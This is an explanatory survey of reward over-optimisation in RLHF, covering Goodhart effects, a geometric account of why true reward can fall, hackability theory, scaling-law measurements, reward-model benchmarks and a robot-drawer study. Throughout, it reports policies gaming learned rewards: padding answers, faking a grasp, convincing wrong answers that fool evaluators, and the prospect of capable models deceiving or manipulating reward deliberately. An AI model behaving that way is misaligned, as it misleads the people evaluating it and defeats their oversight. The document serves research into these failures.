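The causal effect occurs when a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers may be both better and longer, so picking the longest of several ordinary answers tends to pick an informative one. A trained policy can instead lengthen its answers with padding, which doesn't make them more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones, with smaller gains than predicted. This is reasonable if the padding is harmless, but the true reward can fall if the feature itself lowers quality. The spinning arm in the Reacher task is an example of this, and its enormous speed makes it an extremal case too.

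The adversarial effect requires another agent with different goals. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on votes from a public website, and a company organises votes for responses that recommend its products. The reward model then gives higher scores to such recommendations, and training makes them more common. The more the company's interests conflict with those of the users, the further true reward can fall. The policy could also be the adversary, if it had its own goals and manipulated the reward to achieve them.

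These categories overlap and are open to dispute. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post, objects that the adversarial category is very broad and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The distinction is still useful here because, unlike the other three effects, noise of the kind in the best-of-100 example can't make performance fall.

### Training changes what there is to choose from

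Best-of-n chooses among n responses sampled from the reference policy, so it can make any response at most n times as likely as before. If the responses in the preference data also came from the reference policy, and the reward model's average absolute error on them is δ, then its average absolute error on the responses best-of-n selects is at most nδ. This bound is weak for large n, but training the policy against the reward model has no comparable limit.

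In training, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a feature that r̂ overrates, and each update doubles the odds of that feature. After 14 updates, 62% of responses have it. Best-of-n would need about 9,700 draws per prompt to reach the same share, even if it always selected a response with the feature when one was drawn. The updated policy also produces more exaggerated versions of the feature that were previously too rare to appear, and r̂ may score these even higher. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. In best-of-n, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

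The reward model therefore has to score responses that look less and less like those in the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can prevent training from reaching the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. If the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the parameters that best fit the original responses generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's responses. In the length example, a straight line fitted to answers below 200 tokens slopes upwards, but one fitted to answers of 400 to 600 tokens slopes downwards.

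With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent the true reward would avoid this problem. With limited data, its errors on rare responses would still matter, because training can make those responses common. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for language models. Like the earlier bound for discounted returns, it depends on the reward model's fit and the coverage of its data. More comparisons can improve the fit, and comparisons of responses closer to those the new policy writes can improve the coverage.

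Over-optimisation also occurs outside language models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language-model task. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the imperfect reward was average speed. The two were correlated when cars followed an ordinary model of human driving. After reinforcement learning on average speed, the correlation broke down, and the true reward was lower than under the original driving policy. The same happened in the other three tasks. Not all of the imperfect rewards in the study were learned from comparisons.

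A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs is also a weaker predictor of results for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Wen, Lou and colleagues measured the rank correlation between this accuracy and the resulting policy's gold-reward performance, and found 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

### Deception is not required

This can happen without the policy intending to mislead anyone. In best-of-n, the model that writes the responses never receives a score, but the selected response's score is too high on average. In training, the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether the score is deserved or comes from an error.

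Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. If people can't tell an apparent grasp from a real one, the learned reward will favour both, and training can reinforce the apparent grasp even if the policy has no information about the people watching. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) likewise attributes the more convincing wrong answers in the reading experiment to training with a reward model that had learned the evaluators' biases.

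A policy deceives people deliberately only if it represents what they are likely to believe and chooses a response because it would give them a false belief. Its answers might look the same as those of a policy that has only learned which answers score well, and a reward model that overrates convincing wrong answers would reinforce both. A rising learned reward and falling quality are therefore not enough to show intent. Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies, which had at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak to manipulate the reward strategically. They warned that their results might not hold for systems that could, and their assumption is much less safe for the far more capable models of 2026.

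## Why true performance can rise and then fall as optimisation continues

True performance can rise and then fall simply because there are limits to what a policy can do, even if the learned reward has no extreme errors and no special flaw at the highest scores. For example, a policy can't take an action less than 0% of the time. When training reaches such a limit, it can raise the learned return further only by changing something else, and that change may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues describe this process geometrically. Their account applies to any imperfect reward that stands in for the true one (a proxy reward), whether or not it was learned from comparisons.

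### A shape with flat sides

An occupancy measure has one number for each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The achievable points are those where no count is negative and the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so the achievable points form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Every other achievable point is a weighted average of corners.

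The return is the dot product η · r, so each reward defines a direction in this space. Moving in that direction raises the return fastest, and moving at right angles to it leaves the return unchanged. The polytope has fewer dimensions than the space around it, so only the part of the reward that lies parallel to the polytope affects how policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two rewards as the angle between these parts. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

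Suppose training starts inside the polytope, where every action has some probability, and always moves in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. At first it can move straight along the learned direction. If the true direction is less than 90° away, the true return must also rise.

Eventually the path meets a side of the polytope, because the probability of some action has fallen to zero. The fastest way to keep raising the learned return is then to move along that side. If this new direction is more than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true return starts to fall. This can happen only if the angle between the true and learned rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and a line pointing straight out of the side. The second angle shrinks as the path turns from one side to the next, so the risk of a decline grows as optimisation continues. But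 the true return can also keep rising after a turn, so there may be no decline at all.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. That is easier to believe for small environments than for language models. A reader of their blog post about the paper doubted that reinforcement learning of language models works much like this.

### An example with two states

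The paper illustrates the geometry with an example that has two states, two actions in each, a discount factor of 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state. It compares a true reward with two proxies. The reward tables show that one proxy lies halfway between the true reward and the other proxy, but the text mistakenly describes this halfway proxy as the more distant one.

In the original environment, actions lead to each state with various probabilities. Simpler movements give the same pattern with less arithmetic. In state 0, let the agent either stay or leave for state 1. From state 1 it always comes back, by route A or route B. With the paper's numbers, the rewards are:

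| Choice | True reward | Nearer proxy | Farther proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 0 | 0.170 | 0.248 | 0.325 |
| Leave state 0 | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.165 |
| Come back by route A | 0.538 | 0.467 | 0.396 |
| Come back by route B | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.114 |

Route A is better than route B under all three rewards, but only the farther proxy makes staying in state 0 better than leaving. Ignoring discounting, leaving and coming back by route A gives a total true reward of 0.766 over two steps, while staying gives 0.340. Under the nearer proxy, the round trip gives 0.663 and staying gives 0.496. Under the farther proxy, the round trip gives 0.561 and staying gives 0.650.

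With two choices to make, the polytope is a flat four-sided figure. The nearer proxy is 15.6° from the true reward and the farther one 39.7°, so at first both should lead to better behaviour. Following the steepest path from a policy that chooses at random gives these returns:

| | Farther proxy: proxy return | Farther proxy: true return | Nearer proxy: proxy return | Nearer proxy: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
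| Random policy | 2.48 | 2.34 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| Where the path meets a side | 3.02 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.14 |
| End of training | 3.29 | 1.88 | 3.32 | 3.83 |

At first, the policy mainly learns to avoid route B, which raises the return under every reward. The path meets a side when the policy stops taking route B entirely, and after that only the choice in state 0 can change. Training on the farther proxy then makes the agent stay more and more often, until the true return falls below that of the random policy. Training on the nearer proxy makes it leave more often, until it reaches the best policy under the true reward.

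The farther proxy was wrong about state 0 from the start, but true performance rose at first because improvement on the other choice outweighed the harm from this error. Performance began to fall once the other choice could not be improved further.

### How often random proxies caused a decline

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues surveyed four kinds of small environment:

- Grids between 2 and 14 squares wide, where the task ends in two opposite corners. The rewards were either random penalties with a prize at the end, or penalties everywhere except along one path to the goal.
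- Grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, where an agent moving next to the cliff could slip and fall.
- Environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions.
- Trees in which each action leads down a different branch, and half of the end points lead back to the root.

For each environment, the researchers drew two rewards at random and set a random share of the values to zero. One was the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures of the two, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it. The researchers then computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, using two methods that start with nearly random behaviour and end with the best policy for the proxy. One method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward and gradually shrinks that bonus. The other makes actions with higher long-term value increasingly likely.

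The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, each of which covered one proxy and one method. The choice of method made little difference.

Large declines were much rarer than small ones. In the separate tests on random environments, declines under more distant proxies were larger and tended to start earlier (the correlation between distance and the position of the peak was −0.34). The number of states had no clear effect, which is some reason to expect the problem in larger environments too.

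The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of environments and on how many of the proxies were close to the true reward, both of which the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often RLHF goes wrong. It also counts any decline, however small. More importantly, the proxies were not learned from comparisons. They were made by mixing in a random reward, which spreads the error over all states and actions, whereas a reward fitted to comparisons may be accurate for familiar behaviour and badly wrong elsewhere. The experiment does show that declines can occur without the weaknesses specific to learned rewards.

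### Stopping before the decline

A developer who knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy can work out when it is safe to continue training. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true direction is θ away from the proxy on the side opposite the step, so the angle between the step and the true direction is φ + θ. The step can't lower the true return if this angle is at most 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is at least sin θ.

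The cosine can be calculated from the proxy's returns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for two policies A and B, some reward within θ of the proxy gives B a lower return than A exactly when

(J_r̂(B) − J_r̂(A)) / ‖η^B − η^A‖ < sin θ × ‖Mr̂‖,

where Mr̂ is the part of the proxy that lies along the polytope and ‖ ‖ means length. The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of movement in the polytope. The rule is to stop at the last policy before this gain drops below the threshold. If the gain per unit of movement only ever falls during training, as it does on the steepest path, this policy also has the best worst-case true return of all the policies along the way.

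In the two-state example, the gain under the farther proxy drops to 19% of its initial rate when the path meets the side. This is below the 64% threshold for θ = 39.7°, so the rule stops training there, at the peak true return of 2.97. Under the nearer proxy, the gain drops to 23%, which is below the 27% threshold for θ = 15.6°. The rule therefore stops this run too, at a true return of 3.14, although continuing would have raised it to 3.83. Continuing would have lowered the return under other rewards at the same angle, and the rule cannot distinguish the true reward from these.

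In the survey, the rule prevented a decline in every run, but it was expensive:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids with a prize at the end | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

These figures are for the method with the randomness bonus, and the other method gave similar ones. The averages include runs in which stopping early gained true reward because it avoided a large decline. A line fitted to the runs with a decline suggests that stopping early neither gained nor lost true reward on average when the decline was about a fifth of the gap between the worst and the best policy. The fit is loose, but small declines were more common than large ones, so a developer who only wants the highest average performance would often do better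 without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

A reader of the blog post pointed out that a policy stopped at the first side still chooses many of its actions at random. In the two-state example, the policy trained on the farther proxy leaves state 0 about 40% of the time when the rule stops it. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so individual runs can still turn out badly.

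A penalty on KL divergence can have a similar effect to stopping early, because it also limits how far the policy moves.

### The bound on the angle

The guarantee depends entirely on θ. If the developer's bound on θ is too small, the policy's true performance may fall as much as it would have without the rule, and if the bound is too large, training stops sooner than it needs to.

Another reader's example shows why the bound matters. Suppose the proxy rewards the video game character Mario for moving right. Early in training, moving right also makes him more likely to fall into the first pit, so a reward for falling into pits rises too. Further training teaches him to jump over the pit, which lowers that second reward. A rule that had to protect every reward that rises at first would stop training before Mario cleared the pit. Someone else replied that a bound on the angle excludes rewards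 this opposed to the proxy, which is correct if somebody can justify a tight enough bound.

The researchers could calculate the angle in their experiments because they knew both rewards. For a reward fitted to comparisons, they suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward, though both are difficult. The angle depends on all states and actions, including ones the current policy almost never reaches, and held-out comparisons can largely miss errors in those, as they did for the feeding robot.

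The strongest criticism of the paper in the blog discussion came from a reader who argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that stop working altogether in unfamiliar conditions, not proxies that are slightly wrong everywhere. An example is when the British paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them. One of the paper's authors agreed that two rewards can seem close on ordinary behaviour and be far apart by the paper's measure, and that many of the quantities it uses are hard to estimate. The paper's geometric argument still covers such cases, since a large error in unfamiliar states widens the angle between the proxy and the true reward. But the developer would have to know about the error to set the right bound on that angle, and a developer who knew about it would find it simpler to correct the reward.

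The rule also requires occupancy measures. Estimating them by running the policy is slow and noisy in a large environment. For a language model, it would mean estimating probabilities over an enormous number of possible responses.

Other worst-case methods need a similar assumption. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, so someone must choose that correlation.

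### Which proxies could never cause a decline

A developer wouldn't need a stopping rule if the proxy were good enough that raising its return could never lower the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two rewards r₁ and r₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

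Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. They may still differ, because two policies can have equal returns under one reward and unequal returns under the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable, because whenever one selection of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, its true reward is at least as high. If the proxy gives nothing for the bedroom either, the rewards become hackable, because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. Ignoring small differences between the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. Counting the cleaned rooms is an unhackable proxy when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when they are 1, 1.5 and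 3, because then the most valuable room is worth more than the other two together.

The safe proxies in this example are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

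Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy at any point inside the polytope can move a little way in every direction along it. If the two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A reward learned from finite data will almost never match the true ranking of all policies, so it will almost certainly be hackable.

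#### Fewer policies

The theorem holds even for the set of all policies whose return is within some small distance of the best. It also holds for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state but sometimes explore. This is because both sets allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies in exactly the same way. They gradually change the true reward until two policies are tied, just before their order would reverse, and use the reward at that point as the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends this theory to agents with inaccurate models of their environment, adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one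 line. If they do, any reward that ties two policies ties them all.

A finite environment has a finite set of deterministic policies. In the two-state example there are four, and the nearer proxy ranks them exactly as the true reward does. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that fitting a reward to comparisons would find it, and the farther proxy is hackable even on those four policies. Neural networks that output probabilities can also represent far more policies than a finite list that someone could check in advance.

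#### A possible reversal is not a prediction

The theorem doesn't establish how often training lowers the true return. A proxy is hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never move from one to the other. In the two-state example, the nearer proxy is hackable on the full set of policies. Its return is 2.59 for the policy that always stays in state 0 and always takes route A, and 2.18 for the policy that always leaves and takes route B 60% of the time. The true returns are 1.88 and 2.41 respectively. Training on this proxy still raised the true return to its maximum, because it didn't move from one of these policies to the other.

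The definition also counts harmless reversals. For a robot learning to wash dishes, a behaviour that solved climate change would have a low proxy return and a very high true return. This makes the rewards hackable under the definition, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that behaviour and then unlearn it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring small differences in true return or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. The second option would come closer to measuring the risk, but it requires a theory of the paths training takes.

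They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating it before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every path, and they also note that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

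*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy under the repaired proxy has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. This would rule out the outcome of the farther proxy, where the true return ended below its starting point. Because the guarantee compares only these two policies, it would still allow the true return to rise well above its final level during training and then fall back.

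## Measurements of over-optimisation

The geometry explains how true performance can fall during training, but measuring the fall requires knowing the true reward at many stages of optimisation. Asking people is expensive, because neighbouring stages differ only slightly and it takes many judgements to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using their gold reward model in place of human judges. Their 2022 study was the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation in language models, and many later studies copy its design.

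### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold reward always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10% for testing and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller models because these did hardly better than chance.

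They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each learned reward and tracked the gold reward throughout. They used best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy gradient method. They set the reference policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

Their measure of distance from the reference policy, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, provided that no two responses tie, so d is 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000. Two short formulas fitted the gold reward, R:

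best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak:

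| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. For example, with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain would peak at 4 nats, which is about 150 draws per prompt, and fall to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Few developers will ever sample that much, so the practical danger with best-of-n is mostly wasted effort and a moderate decline.

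Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different ones on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for either. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but this was not a true advance prediction. That formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward itself.

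### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models did better, and the constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, and only β fell as size increased. These trends made it possible to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes barely improved on guessing, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, so the reward models needed new comparisons.

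Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model's errors faster. They compared only their usual policy and one of 6 billion parameters, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward.

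Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When the gold reward was plotted against the learned reward instead, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

### People, noise and newer models

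The main limitation, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gold reward is itself a model. The experiment defines good output as whatever that model scores highly, so it leaves out every difference between the choices evaluators make and what they want. The learned reward models also had the same architecture as the gold one and may have shared some of its quirks. They would be less likely to share the quirks of human evaluators, so the experiment may understate the problem. The labels contained no mistakes, and the GPT-3 models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the values of α and β are of little use for a current system. The rise and fall of the gold reward is more likely to carry over, and the researchers saw visually similar curves in a second environment, WebGPT.

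In the 2024 reading and programming experiment, training raised human evaluators' approval but barely improved correctness. A gold reward model can't reveal this kind of over-optimisation. Because the experiment compared results only before and after training, it can't locate a peak in correctness.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the learned models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a recent open model. They then used 128 new prompts to find the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n had the highest gold reward.

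The peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a formula of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. Using log M without the square root gave 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two. For the larger reward models with noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root. The slow growth is thus better established than the exact formula. Growth was also slow with noisy labels. When the researchers drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them, the same formula still accounted for about 95% of the variation.

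Their theory gives a reason to expect this. Let the gold rewards of all responses be independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and let a fraction p of the responses be possible answers to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt, and they carry no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the highest of those 2pM draws. A policy within K nats of the reference policy also can't gain more than σ√(2K), and together these limits give

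gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For σ = 1, p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The bound also suggests stopping once K exceeds roughly log(pM), because optimising further can't add to the guaranteed maximum and only leaves more room for over-optimisation.

The assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about other responses is false for neural networks, and these reward models did well on prompts they had never seen. The experiment therefore supports the formula more than the explanation. It also used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The greater variety of prompts may account for much of the improvement. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer can't do. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting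 a fixed set of responses, without training any policies.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Since developers can't measure the gold reward, they usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. To test this practice, Wen and colleagues calculated the gain in gold reward from optimising each learned reward, as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. In a straight-line fit, accuracy would account for about 57% of the variation in this fraction for best-of-n, but only 41% for PPO.

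For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs measured whether the reward model could distinguish middling responses from poor ones. For PPO, they measured whether it could distinguish excellent responses from middling ones, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further up the quality scale. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two helped only a little, raising the best rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.69. Surprisingly, taking the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help.

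Public benchmarks can be poor guides to how well a reward model works in training. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best reward models' scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with results after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

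Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. When they ran PPO with 17 reward models, the score was useful mainly for identifying bad reward models. The policy's average benchmark result was 54.1 before training, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised it to roughly 60.

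Some reward models with top scores did badly in PPO because they didn't suit the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models made from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 gave much worse results than those made from Tulu, even though both families share the Llama 3.1 base model. Results also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy rather than download the model. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether policies get worse as training continues, because they reported the best version of each policy saved during training.

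### A reward can be accurate and still teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified one reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy gradient methods also use the distances between them. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response equally often, and two reward models both score the good one higher. The first scores them 0.51 and 0.50, so each score is only 0.005 from the average and the policy hardly changes. The second scores them 1 and 0, which makes the gradient a hundred times as large.

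Multiplying the scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but not in general, because the reward model may already spread its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never writes. The speed of training depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the current policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

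Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward model may work well for one language model and badly for another. This could partly explain the mismatches in the RewardBench 2 experiment, although Malik and colleagues didn't test it. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards.

In their main experiment, a large reward model served as the gold reward for training a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. They compared five learned rewards, the gold reward itself, and a version of the gold reward with the same order but compressed differences, all normalised to a common scale. These are the correlations with the rise in gold reward after one pass through the prompts:

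| Property of the reward | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical, because it comes from only seven rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. The compressed reward, which was perfectly accurate, did worse than the less accurate learned ones. For about the first two passes, training on some learned rewards worked better than training on the gold reward, much as the simulated robots of 2017 did slightly better with a learned reward than with the true one. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

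High variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not improve. A developer who stops early may therefore prefer a reward with high variance, while accuracy matters more as training continues.

### Judges that reason before they answer

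A generative reward model can be more accurate if it reasons before giving its verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning also makes it better for training policies, using creative writing as the task. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first. The policies wrote pairs of stories and learned directly from a judge's verdicts, without numerical scores.

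The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with them had a lower peak gold rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points. From their peak to the end of training, policies lost an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with non-reasoning judges. In one comparison, a policy's rating rose to 803 under a trained reasoning judge and then fell to 501, while a policy with an untrained judge finished at 542. One judge produced a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

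The variance argument doesn't directly explain this, since the verdicts have no distances between them. Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning that leads to the right verdict on human stories may become unreliable on the policy's stories, but they didn't test this. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible.

Larger policies sometimes declined sooner in this study. With reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the smallest policy near the end of the run. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared the peaks by KL divergence rather than by number of steps.

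The gold rating is questionable here. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly, though human readers might well object to the repetition. The gold judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

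### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In robotics, researchers can often observe the true outcome without a gold reward model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this in *CriticHack* to study visual reward models, which score a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers. The simulator recorded whether it did so, opened the upper drawer instead, or failed in some other way. The researchers trained the same starting policy on a reward model called Robometer and, for comparison, on the simulator's record of task completion. They ran each version five times, with 5,040 attempts per run.

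| Share of attempts | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Failed and opened the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |

If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, training with Robometer didn't improve the total benefit. A developer who checked only the success rate would have missed this and been satisfied with Robometer. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect. So did Robometer on a real robot arm, where the share of wrong drawers rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

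The usual accuracy check would also have missed the problem. Before training, the chance that Robometer scored a random success above a random failure was 0.85. When the failure was a wrong drawer, that chance was only 0.54, little better than a coin toss. Wrong drawers made up 17% of the failures, and the other 83% were easy to recognise, with a chance of about 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average:

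0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r̂/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When optimisation is light, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong drawers 0.61, against an overall average of 0.32, so training should make both more common at the expense of the other failures. Wrong drawers could therefore become more common without Robometer scoring them higher than successes. In a more restricted form of training, where optimisation concentrated on the highest scores, wrong drawers came to dominate and the success rate did fall.

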